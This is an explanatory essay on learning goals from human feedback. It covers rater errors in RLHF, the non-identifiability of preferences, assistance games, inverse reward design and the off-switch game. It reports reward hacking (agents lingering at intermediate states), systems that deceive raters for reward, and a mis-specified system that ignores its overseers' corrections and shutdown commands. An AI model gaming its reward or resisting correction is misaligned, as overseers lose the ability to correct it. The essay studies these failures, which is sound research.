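He also draws the much stronger conclusion that a sufficiently powerful AI that perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill them, since it could also obtain high rewards by deceiving or replacing them. This conclusion depends on further claims, which take up most of the list, about how capable such systems will be and how they will pursue their goals. The point about regular errors does not depend on these claims and applies equally to a system that summarises forum posts.

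By 2023 RLHF had become the main method of fine-tuning language models before release. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides its problems into "tractable" ones, which better practice could solve, and "fundamental" ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. The paper classes mistakes caused by haste or inattention as tractable. It classes as fundamental the problems that people judge difficult work badly, even with perfect information and plenty of time, and that they can be misled. Its evidence includes a 2022 study in which people checking a model's summaries with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors, and another study in which people overlooked security holes that AI assistants had put into code.

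The models in those studies are now very old, but this does not weaken the point much, since the readers made the mistakes and newer models produce work that is harder to check. The help available to raters has changed more, as a later section discusses. Casper and colleagues themselves described the line between tractable and fundamental problems as soft. They also noted that developers usually evaluate the finished system by human approval, the same signal they trained it on, so the evaluation tends to miss the errors that training missed.

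### Why predicting people is not enough

It is difficult for a system to learn the raters' errors and correct for them. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 backflip paper, explained why in a post called *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even with these advantages, Christiano considers it a wide open problem to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

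The table includes the person's answer to every comparison anyone could show her, so no data collection could improve on it. But it only helps a system predict her, and even a perfectly accurate model of her only lets the system do what she would do, including her mistakes. To do better, the system needs to know which parts of her behaviour express what she wants and which are mistakes. Christiano calls modelling those mistakes "the main affair".

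Machine learning ordinarily improves a model by checking its predictions against data. But two models of a person can make identical predictions and differ in which of her actions they count as mistakes, and then no data can distinguish between them. Researchers usually assume something simple, such as that people choose at random with a bias towards better options. Christiano accepts that this works in narrow domains where people behave nearly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

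Mindermann and Armstrong proved a version of this in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which expresses what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and includes her skills, biases and lapses. Only the behaviour is visible. Their theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

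Suppose a rater always picks the longer of two summaries. She may want long summaries and choose well. She may want thorough ones and use length as a rough sign of thoroughness, or she may want short ones and always choose the wrong one. She would make the same choices in all three cases. What she wants is therefore not identifiable from her choices, meaning that no number of them would determine it uniquely.

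This failure of identifiability is serious, unlike the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry rewards, which is harmless. The reward functions that fit the behaviour include the exact opposite of the true one, so whatever a system does in response, its loss under at least one of them is at least half of the largest loss possible.

### Simplicity and modest assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong claim that preferring simple explanations, as scientists do when many theories fit the same observations, does not help us infer what a person wants from her behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, some absurd explanations are very simple, such as that the person wants nothing and merely carries out her behaviour, or that her only goal is to do exactly what she does. Neither needs much beyond a description of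 the behaviour. The explanation that she wants the opposite of what she really wants, and reliably fails to get it, needs a program only slightly longer than the true explanation does.

The mirror image is the strongest part of the argument. The claim that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, as Mindermann and Armstrong say. They support it by pointing to how detailed human biases are. In the anchoring effect, for instance, an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for things, and it seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine. But if a person's behaviour really does come from her goals and biases acting together, describing them may still be the shortest way to describe the behaviour, even if that description is long.

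Armstrong later argued more briefly, in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so some of it must come from elsewhere. One can reply, as before, that the laws of physics also contain more information than the observations they explain, and simplicity seems to serve physicists well enough. But this reply does not rule out the mirror-image explanation, in which the preferences and biases are both reversed.

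The assumption that people choose what they want more often than what they do not want rules out the mirror image, in which people want the opposite of what they choose. The Bradley-Terry formula includes this assumption and the theorem leaves it out, so the theorem does not refute RLHF. Mindermann and Armstrong see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few minimal assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer preferences. People constantly work out what others want and when others are acting against their own wishes, and their conclusions often agree. They must be relying on shared assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong suggests that an AI with a good grasp of human concepts might need only a brief pointer to those assumptions.

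One entry in Christiano's table is what the person would say about a summary after a month with all the relevant facts. A developer could also treat this considered judgement as the person's intent. This is still an assumption, since nothing in the table marks the entry as special, but many people would accept it. The practical difficulty is that a learner has to infer this judgement from quick answers.

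Mindermann and Armstrong point to earlier work that shows how much damage the usual assumption can do. In that work, a wrong model of the person led to disastrous decisions made with great confidence. There are now two more specific accounts of the damage when the feedback consists of comparisons. One concerns what raters fail to notice, and the other concerns what they have in mind when they choose.

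### Differences that raters overlook

In an example from Casper and colleagues, option A is always worth 1, and raters always see this. Option B is worth 10, but raters recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise think it is worthless, so they prefer A in 60% of comparisons. Even if B really were worthless whenever they thought so, it would be worth 4 on average, which is still more than A. A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores A higher by 0.41. With the KL penalty coefficient Stiennon and colleagues used, a perfectly trained model that began with no preference would produce A more than 3,000 times as often as B.

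Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, developed a general theory of such cases. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the chance of choosing one option divided by the chance of choosing the other. An even split has log-odds of 0. Xing replaces this with

log-odds = d + a × Δ

where Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after full consideration, a is the attention that the comparison receives, and d is a default, such as a habit of favouring the first option or the more confident one.

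If the rater has no default, a difference of 0.2 that she examines fully (a = 1) and a difference of 2 that she barely examines (a = 0.1) both give log-odds of 0.2, so she picks the better option 55% of the time in each case. Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The Bradley-Terry formula treats both as a reward gap of 0.2. The hidden kind is the worrying one, because a fluent answer with a subtle and dangerous mistake may well split raters evenly.

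More labels can help with hidden differences, but many may be needed. If the difference between two options is 2, Xing's bound requires at least 2 labels to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error when the options are fully examined, and at least 82 when attention falls to a tenth. These figures assume no default and a known level of attention. If attention is zero, no number of labels is enough.

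Attention that varies from pair to pair can also put the fitted rewards in the wrong order. Xing's example has three options whose true values are A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. B and C might be the same summary except that C has a wrong date, which is easy to spot when the two are side by side. A is organised differently, so it is harder to compare with either of them. In the table, e is a small positive number.

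| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Observed log-odds | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | e | e | −2e/3 |
| A over C | 2 | e/2 | e | 8e/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5e | 5e | 10e/3 |

When e is 0.2, raters choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Every majority is right, but no set of scores can reproduce all three results. If A is ahead of B by e and B is ahead of C by 5e, then A should be ahead of C by 6e, but the raters put it ahead by only e.

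The fitted rewards are a compromise between the observations. Let C's reward be 0, A's be x and B's be y. When all three pairs are equally common and e is small, the best fit satisfies 2x − y = 2e and 2y − x = 4e, which gives x = 8e/3 and y = 10e/3. The fit spreads the contradiction of 5e evenly, so it misses each observation by 5e/3. This error is large enough to reverse the order of A and B, so B gets the highest reward although it lost to A.

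The error in this example comes entirely from reducing the comparisons to a single score per option, since the observed frequencies are exact, as if from unlimited data, and nothing has yet been trained against the rewards. A simpler rule, choosing the option that wins a majority against each of the others, would have picked A.

That rule works here because the raters have no defaults. Weak attention then shrinks a majority but never reverses it, so the order of the options can be recovered, though not the sizes of the differences between them. Xing proves that if raters may have defaults, any set of rewards can explain the comparisons. This is the same problem as with planners and reward functions, and the result again depends on how much one is willing to assume about people.

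### Evidence from human votes

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models would add up to zero. In the example above, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to e + 5e − e, or 5e.

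Xing started with 57,477 contests between 64 models, dropped the ties (31%), and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the pattern in the log-odds unexplained. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and 4.2% or more about 8 times in 1,000 (p = 0.008).

A single score per model does not quite fit the votes, but the estimated misfit is only 0.0013 bits per comparison after a correction for chance. Its cause is also uncertain. The votes combine different people and different questions, and Xing points out that pooling can create loops even if every voter is perfectly attentive. The website also chose which models to pair. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides weakens the evidence for a misfit to p = 0.06. When Xing separated the votes by subject, the misfit was largest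 for programming questions. This would be expected if attention were the cause, but it could also be chance (p = 0.088). There was no misfit for mathematics, which is odd because checking mathematics also takes attention.

The test would miss an ordinary bias. If raters consistently favour a familiar format, each option's score includes a bonus for its format. The scores still fit perfectly and the loops still add up to zero, but the ranking can be wrong.

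A second dataset suggests that people's response times contain information that their labels don't. In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the right answer was always known. Participants' sensitivity to the same difference varied by a factor of six. Their choices showed which bar was closer but almost nothing about how much closer. Their response times gave some indication of this, falling from 2.2 seconds, when the bars were equally close, to 1.4 seconds, when the difference was largest. An even split may therefore mean something different when people answer slowly than when they answer quickly. Judging angles is very different from judging essays, but annotation platforms usually record response times already, and trying this on real feedback would take little extra work.

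### Means mistaken for ends

The last of these arguments applies even if raters make no mistakes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice is sensible either way, and the assistant cannot tell from it which is true.

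The same ambiguity affects comparisons of short clips. A rater who sees a robot getting into a good position will tend to prefer that clip because of what she expects to happen next. The standard formula treats her preference as a response only to what happened within the clip, so it assigns a reward to the position itself. Marklund et al. prove that if raters compare single steps from the same starting point and judge them by where they lead, then with unlimited data the learned reward of each state equals, up to a constant, the reward an ideal agent could expect from there on.

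Rewarding progress helped the agent in the racing game Enduro, but Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show how it can also do harm. The agent waits in a common state that gives no reward. From there it can reach an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step, and then a goal, where it receives a large reward and returns to the start.

Suppose the goal gives 100 points and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. An agent that keeps repeating the circuit earns about 0.97 points per step. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 points, a twentieth of the goal's reward, for being on the way to the goal. Under the learned reward, the full circuit earns about 1.03 points per step, while staying in the intermediate state forever earns 5. An agent trained on the learned reward will stay there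 and lose a point per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result.

This outcome occurs when the agent can reach the goal only rarely and can linger at a step on the way. In Enduro, an agent cannot keep approaching cars for long without passing them. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is closer to the example. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends any chance of further reward. In a 2018 experiment that Marklund and colleagues recount, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

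Their strongest theorem, that even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to the worst result, applies only to the three-state example, and only when the reward is large enough and the goal rare enough. They also think their formal definition of the confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice. For language models, they describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from comparisons of professional transcripts. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute is a good early step, so raters favour it. Because the rewards stop when a cured patient leaves, the therapist may earn the most learned reward by repeating that first step indefinitely.

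This failure differs from the others because the labels may contain the information the learner needs. In the three-state example, the prospects of a state are its own reward plus the prospects of the state it leads to, minus a constant. Someone who knew how the states connect, and knew that raters judge by prospects, could recover the true rewards by subtraction. The raters' judgement was good enough, but the formula used to interpret it was wrong. Alice's assistant, by contrast, cannot learn whether she likes vegetables from watching her choose between the same two dishes, however many times she does so, though it could ask her.

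## The view that goals should be learned through continued interaction

An assistant that can ask Alice why she chose the vegetables does not have to infer her tastes from her choices alone. Researchers who hold the third view therefore want the system to keep gathering evidence of a person's intent while it works. They treat whatever she says, writes or does as such evidence, including any reward function she has written.

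Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others at the University of California, Berkeley, developed much of the theory behind this view. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues in response that it would be better to put no specific purpose into the machine and to look for designs that provably arrive at the right one as they work.

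Learning goals through continued interaction involves more than collecting extra feedback. In standard RLHF, the system trains as if the reward model's scores were the goal. A system that keeps learning its goals never treats any score as final, so it always has a reason to watch for corrections.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors describe the situation as a game between a person and a robot (a word they use for any AI system), which researchers now usually call an assistance game. At each step both players see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a_H for the person and a_R for the robot. Both then receive the same reward,

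R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot knows only which values θ might take and how probable each was at the start. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that gives the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

Because the players share the reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the person gains by teaching it, although nobody has programmed either to do so. The set-up also avoids having the robot copy the person's desires as if they were its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

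Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method of inferring a reward function from behaviour, assumes that the person acts as she would if the robot were not there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that acting this way often teaches the robot poorly. A paperclip is worth θ, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

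Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1, so on her own she would make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour will infer that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot will infer that she values them equally and make 50 of each, which are worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

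*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a cooking example in which the person waits. This gets no cooking done, but picking up an ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot about which recipe she wants.

These examples matter for the sceptics' argument because someone who knows she is teaching can put more information into her actions than someone who is just doing her work. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a robot can infer from watching alone. Suppose one action is the single best choice under goal A but ties with another for best under goal B. A person who always acts optimally, and breaks ties at random, takes that action every time under A and half the time under B. A robot that starts with even odds and sees her take it can therefore reach only two to one in favour of A, however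 rational it assumes she is. Someone trying to teach can exceed this limit by choosing actions that distinguish the two goals.

In simulations with 500 randomly drawn goals, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors found that robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. However, the simulated teacher knew how the robot would interpret each demonstration, and real teachers often do not. The theory also assumes that the person knows θ, so it applies to someone who cannot put her goal into words but not to someone who has yet to decide what she wants.

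Even with these assumptions, assistance games are hard to solve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with performance guarantees for a repeated version, in which the person's preferences may change from round to round. In the long run, the two players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in general, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, and the assistant to see the true reward after every round. Developers do not know how to measure that reward for tasks like summarisation.

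### A reward function as evidence

People usually do write something down, and the Berkeley researchers also asked what a system should make of it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward function as an observation about what the designer wants, which she made with particular situations in mind. They assume that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour in those situations. If w* is the list of weights in her true reward function, w̃ is the list she wrote and M is the environment she had in mind, then

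P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × w* · φ̃)

φ̃ lists the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M, such as how many steps the robot takes and how many of them are on grass, so w* · φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour. β measures how competent the system assumes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*.

In the example from "Inverse Reward Design", a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so her reward function doesn't penalise lava. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the function literally, it drives through. With inverse reward design, the amount of lava in φ̃ is zero because there was none where she expected the robot to work. A true reward function with a huge penalty for lava therefore explains what she wrote as well as one with no penalty, so her reward function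 gives the system information about grass but none about lava.

A robot that is uncertain about its reward function can still enter the lava. Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible reward functions. In simulations it entered lava less often than a robot that took the specified reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 noisy measurements of each square. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

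This improves on a written specification by trusting it only in situations its writer had considered. But it makes the robot too cautious, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors expected that the robot could make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions, which a later section discusses.

The method also fails if no candidate is close to the true reward function, and it treats the designer's mistakes as random. The second limitation looks serious because participants in the experiment by Booth and colleagues mostly made the same kind of mistake. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, describes the designer as someone who implicitly knows the true reward function and picks a written one that approximately optimises it. A system that assumed this about Booth's participants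 would often have inferred the wrong reward function.

### When an incomplete goal becomes harmful

Continued interaction would be less necessary if incomplete goals usually worked well enough. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when they do not. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The system's goal includes only J of them, where J < L. Resources are limited, so not every combination of attributes is possible, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The system increases its score on the goal until it can go no higher.

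If the system settles into a final state, every attribute that the goal omits will be at its minimum, because otherwise the system could lower it further and use the freed resources for something the goal mentions. This may be harmless if those minimums are acceptable.

The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, which tends to happen when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough lower bound. For any level of utility, however low, some lower bound is low enough that optimising the goal eventually leaves the person below that level. This holds for any J attributes the goal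 mentions and any optimisation method the system uses. The first condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete goal can be optimised along a path that keeps returning to an acceptable level of utility.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. For illustration, suppose the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement quality but plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below 0.

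| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After optimising only revenue and engagement | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| After optimising revenue and diversity, with the others fixed | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| After then optimising engagement and well-being, with the others fixed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

A system whose goal includes only revenue and engagement pushes both to the square root of 50 and lets the other two attributes fall to 0. The site ends up worse than it started. Adding diversity to the goal would help, but utility would still end at 17.3, well short of the maximum of 20. The loss is modest here because no attribute can fall below 0, and the unlimited losses in the theorem require attributes that can fall much further.

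Pursuing the first goal helps at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce and a small sacrifice of diversity and well-being greatly increases both. If the system trades the attributes evenly, utility rises from 16 to 20 before it falls. Someone who stopped the system at that peak would get the best possible result, even though the goal left out half of what she cared about.

### Updating the goal

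Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The system can hold constant everything its goal omits, so that any gain on the goal is a real gain, or the person can replace the goal at regular intervals.

Replacing the goal does not by itself guarantee an improvement, because a system might wreck an attribute the goal omits for a tiny gain before the next update. The safest policy with such a system is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need three more assumptions to guarantee an improvement. The system must not waste resources, so it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a mentioned one. It must change the world slowly relative to how often the goal is updated. The person must also include in the goal the attributes that matter most at the moment.

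They measure how much an attribute matters by its "sensitivity", the utility gained from a small increase in it divided by the resources that increase uses. In the website example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being.

Combining the two remedies reaches the best state if utility and the resource limit are suitably smooth and curved. At each update, the person names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the system trades one against the other while holding the rest fixed. In the example, she might start with revenue and diversity. Trading them until both equal 5 brings utility to 18. Engagement then has the highest sensitivity and well-being the lowest, and trading those two brings utility to 20, even though no goal mentioned more than two attributes.

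This is the clearest theoretical argument for continued interaction, since a series of incomplete goals achieves what no single incomplete goal could. But the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The person has to know what matters most at every update and correctly describe how she values the attributes she names. The system has to leave alone many things that nobody has told it about, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect such systems to remain hard to build. The guarantee also fails if the system changes the world faster than she can react.

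The model does not include human error. A sceptic could accept every theorem in it, because it assumes that the person already has a complete specification in her head and gradually reveals it.

### Repairing a written reward function

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested a practical way to correct a written goal. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the reward function that someone has written and adds a learned correction, g:

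repaired reward = written reward + g

Each round begins by training a system on the current reward. Raters then compare its runs with those of a reference policy, an existing system that need not be very good. These comparisons are used to update g before the next round.

The method trains g differently from an ordinary reward model. When the written function already ranks a pair of runs as the rater did, training keeps g close to zero for both. When it ranks them wrongly, training is biased toward lowering the worse run's score rather than raising the better one's. This assumes that written reward functions usually go wrong by giving too much credit to behaviour nobody foresaw. The pressure to keep g small fades over the rounds, in case this assumption is wrong.

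Hatgis-Kessell and her co-authors used four simulated tasks in which the written reward function is known to cause trouble.

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Behaviour it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low |
| Giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Low costs at the expense of the patient's health |
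| Controlling automated cars on a motorway | Rewards average speed | Cars block the on-ramp so that nobody can join |
| Watering tomatoes on a small grid | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent visits a sprinkler | Some tomatoes never get water |

After two corrections, the repaired reward functions produced much better behaviour than every other method in three of the four tasks. In the traffic task, they did as well as a method that learned a reward function from scratch. By the end, repair had matched or beaten every other method in all four tasks, averaged over three runs each. Its performance was also steadier, while that of some other methods rose and fell as they received more comparisons.

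In the tomato task, the method that learned from scratch had seen many comparisons in which the better run visited more tomatoes. After 1,800 comparisons it had learned to reward standing on a tomato square, and the agent stayed on one. This is the confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues described. The written reward function was flawed, but it contained information that would have taken many comparisons to recover, which is a practical reason for a learner to keep it alongside the labels.

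Another method also kept and corrected the written reward, but this was not sufficient because it compared the flawed system's runs only with one another. In the tomato task, the system headed for the sprinkler in every run, so the comparisons contained no information about the tomatoes in the rest of the grid. Comparisons with the reference policy supplied that information.

A program, rather than people, generated every preference from the true reward function, with some random error. Each round used 361 preferences for the tomatoes and the traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting so many from experts would be prohibitively expensive. Most of the comparisons were between complete runs, and a person might struggle to say which of two 192-step pandemic policies was better. The experiment therefore shows that sound judgements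 can repair a bad reward function, but not whether people could supply those judgements.

Repair can also stop too early. In a small example the researchers constructed, the repaired system performs better than the reference policy, and the written reward also ranks it higher. Nothing then prompts another correction, even though a better option exists.

Training for longer on the repaired reward functions did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but in the insulin task performance eventually got worse. The repaired insulin reward was still a proxy, reliable only up to roughly the amount of optimisation used during the repair. On the interactive view, the answer is to keep repairing the reward. This requires someone to notice the decline, which the researchers could do because they had the true reward.

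### A test with people

Assistance games long remained toy problems, with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 possible goals. Russell, a co-author, has argued that assistance games could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI.

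An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped. Most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of actions, much as a chess program does, and scores them using those predictions.

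To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that assumed people act almost optimally predicted the recorded actions badly and produced the worst assistants. The most useful models combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. These results support the sceptics' point that a learner depends on its assumptions about how people choose, although here a few hours of data were enough to improve them considerably.

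With the best simulated partner, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the partner's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3% and reduced the partner's actions by four.

Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

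Here the assistant learned how high every wall should be from a single broken block, without needing an instruction. Supporters of the interactive view hope for this kind of learning. But the participants could see the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted. The training reward was also based on the true plan of each practice house. The study shows that an assistant can discover a goal that its user already knows in full detail, but it does not test whether interaction helps people whose goals are vague.

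It also doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF. Laidlaw and his co-authors compared their assistant only with imitation, the first stage of the usual training process. They left out the feedback stage because single actions in Minecraft, such as stepping left rather than up, are hard to judge.

They suggest that the approach could later train language models. One model would play a user with a task in mind, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and little to gain from merely looking successful. However, someone would still have to write the task descriptions, and the assistant would learn the judge's interpretation of them.

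### Whether the system would keep deferring

Every version of this approach needs the person to be able to correct the system. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a system has a reason to allow correction. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, is uncertain. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

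Suppose the action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the robot waits, and she knows the value of the action, she will allow it when it is good and prevent it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 9. In general the robot gains

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

by waiting for a person who always decides correctly, where E stands for the average over the robot's uncertainty. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either way. The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone because her decision to use it is informative.

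The robot's reason to wait weakens as it becomes more certain. If it puts the chance of a bad outcome at 1 in 1,000, acting is worth 9.94 and waiting 9.99. But if the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.49, and the robot does better by acting without her. At the original odds, the same error rate leaves waiting well ahead, at 8.3 against 4 for acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong, and note that a car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

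A robot that is certain and wrong will bypass people as readily as one that is certain and right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, turned this into an objection to the whole approach. In Carey's example, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the system calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

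The faulty system values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1. Under its model, a sensible person would recommend that action whatever θ is, so it treats any other instruction as a slip. In 5% of cases the error coincides with θ = 1 and the person loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, more than the 2 she can gain at best. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the system ignores that too. More evidence does not help either, because the system's set of possible reward functions does not include the true one.

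Carey points out that a shutdown button is meant for cases where everything else has gone wrong. The off-switch theorem relies on the robot having correct beliefs about what the person might want, so it offers no protection in those cases. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors recommend giving machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives. But to be safe this way, a system would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and Carey argues that reasoning over all those possibilities is intractable. Developers would have to use approximations, which can contain their own mistakes.

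As a partial remedy, Carey proposes hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command, so that safety depends on one small component rather than on all the system's beliefs. In the example, this raises the person's best expected result from below zero to 0.9. The remedy fails if the system can avoid the situations in which the command works, and a faulty system will avoid them if it expects to gain.

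*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the robot uncertain about the task but treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. On a non-Archimedean scale, some things outweigh any amount of others, so a mistaken estimate of the task's value, however large, need not override an order to stop. People then have to decide on the priority of that order and specify it in advance, rather than have the system learn it from interaction.

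## The view that goals must first be settled and written down

People have to decide before the system runs that a shutdown order outranks every task. Some researchers think people must also decide much more of the goal in advance. Feedback can reveal what a person wants only if she already wants something definite, and in many tasks she doesn't. In those tasks, her answers depend partly on how someone asks the question, and a system trained on them learns a goal that nobody chose. On this view, people should first settle the goal and write it down, then use feedback mainly to check whether the system meets it.

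The evidence that preferences are often unfinished comes from psychology, and most of it is decades older than RLHF.

### Choosing one bet and paying more for another

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports an experiment in a casino in downtown Las Vegas. Players first chose between paired bets. In one pair, the first bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. The experimenters called the safer kind the P bet, for probability, and the kind with the large prize the $ bet.

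Later the same players saw each bet alone and named the smallest number of chips for which they would sell it. A roulette wheel determined the dealer's offer, and the rules made naming an honest price the best strategy. Someone who prefers the P bet should therefore ask more for it than for the other bet.

Most players did the opposite. Over 53 completed games, players chose the P bet 229 times, and 185 of those times (81%) they then asked a higher price for the $ bet. Of the 255 times they chose the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher only 25 times. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that reasonable rates of careless error cannot explain this pattern. In their explanation, people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little, whereas people who choose pay more attention to the odds.

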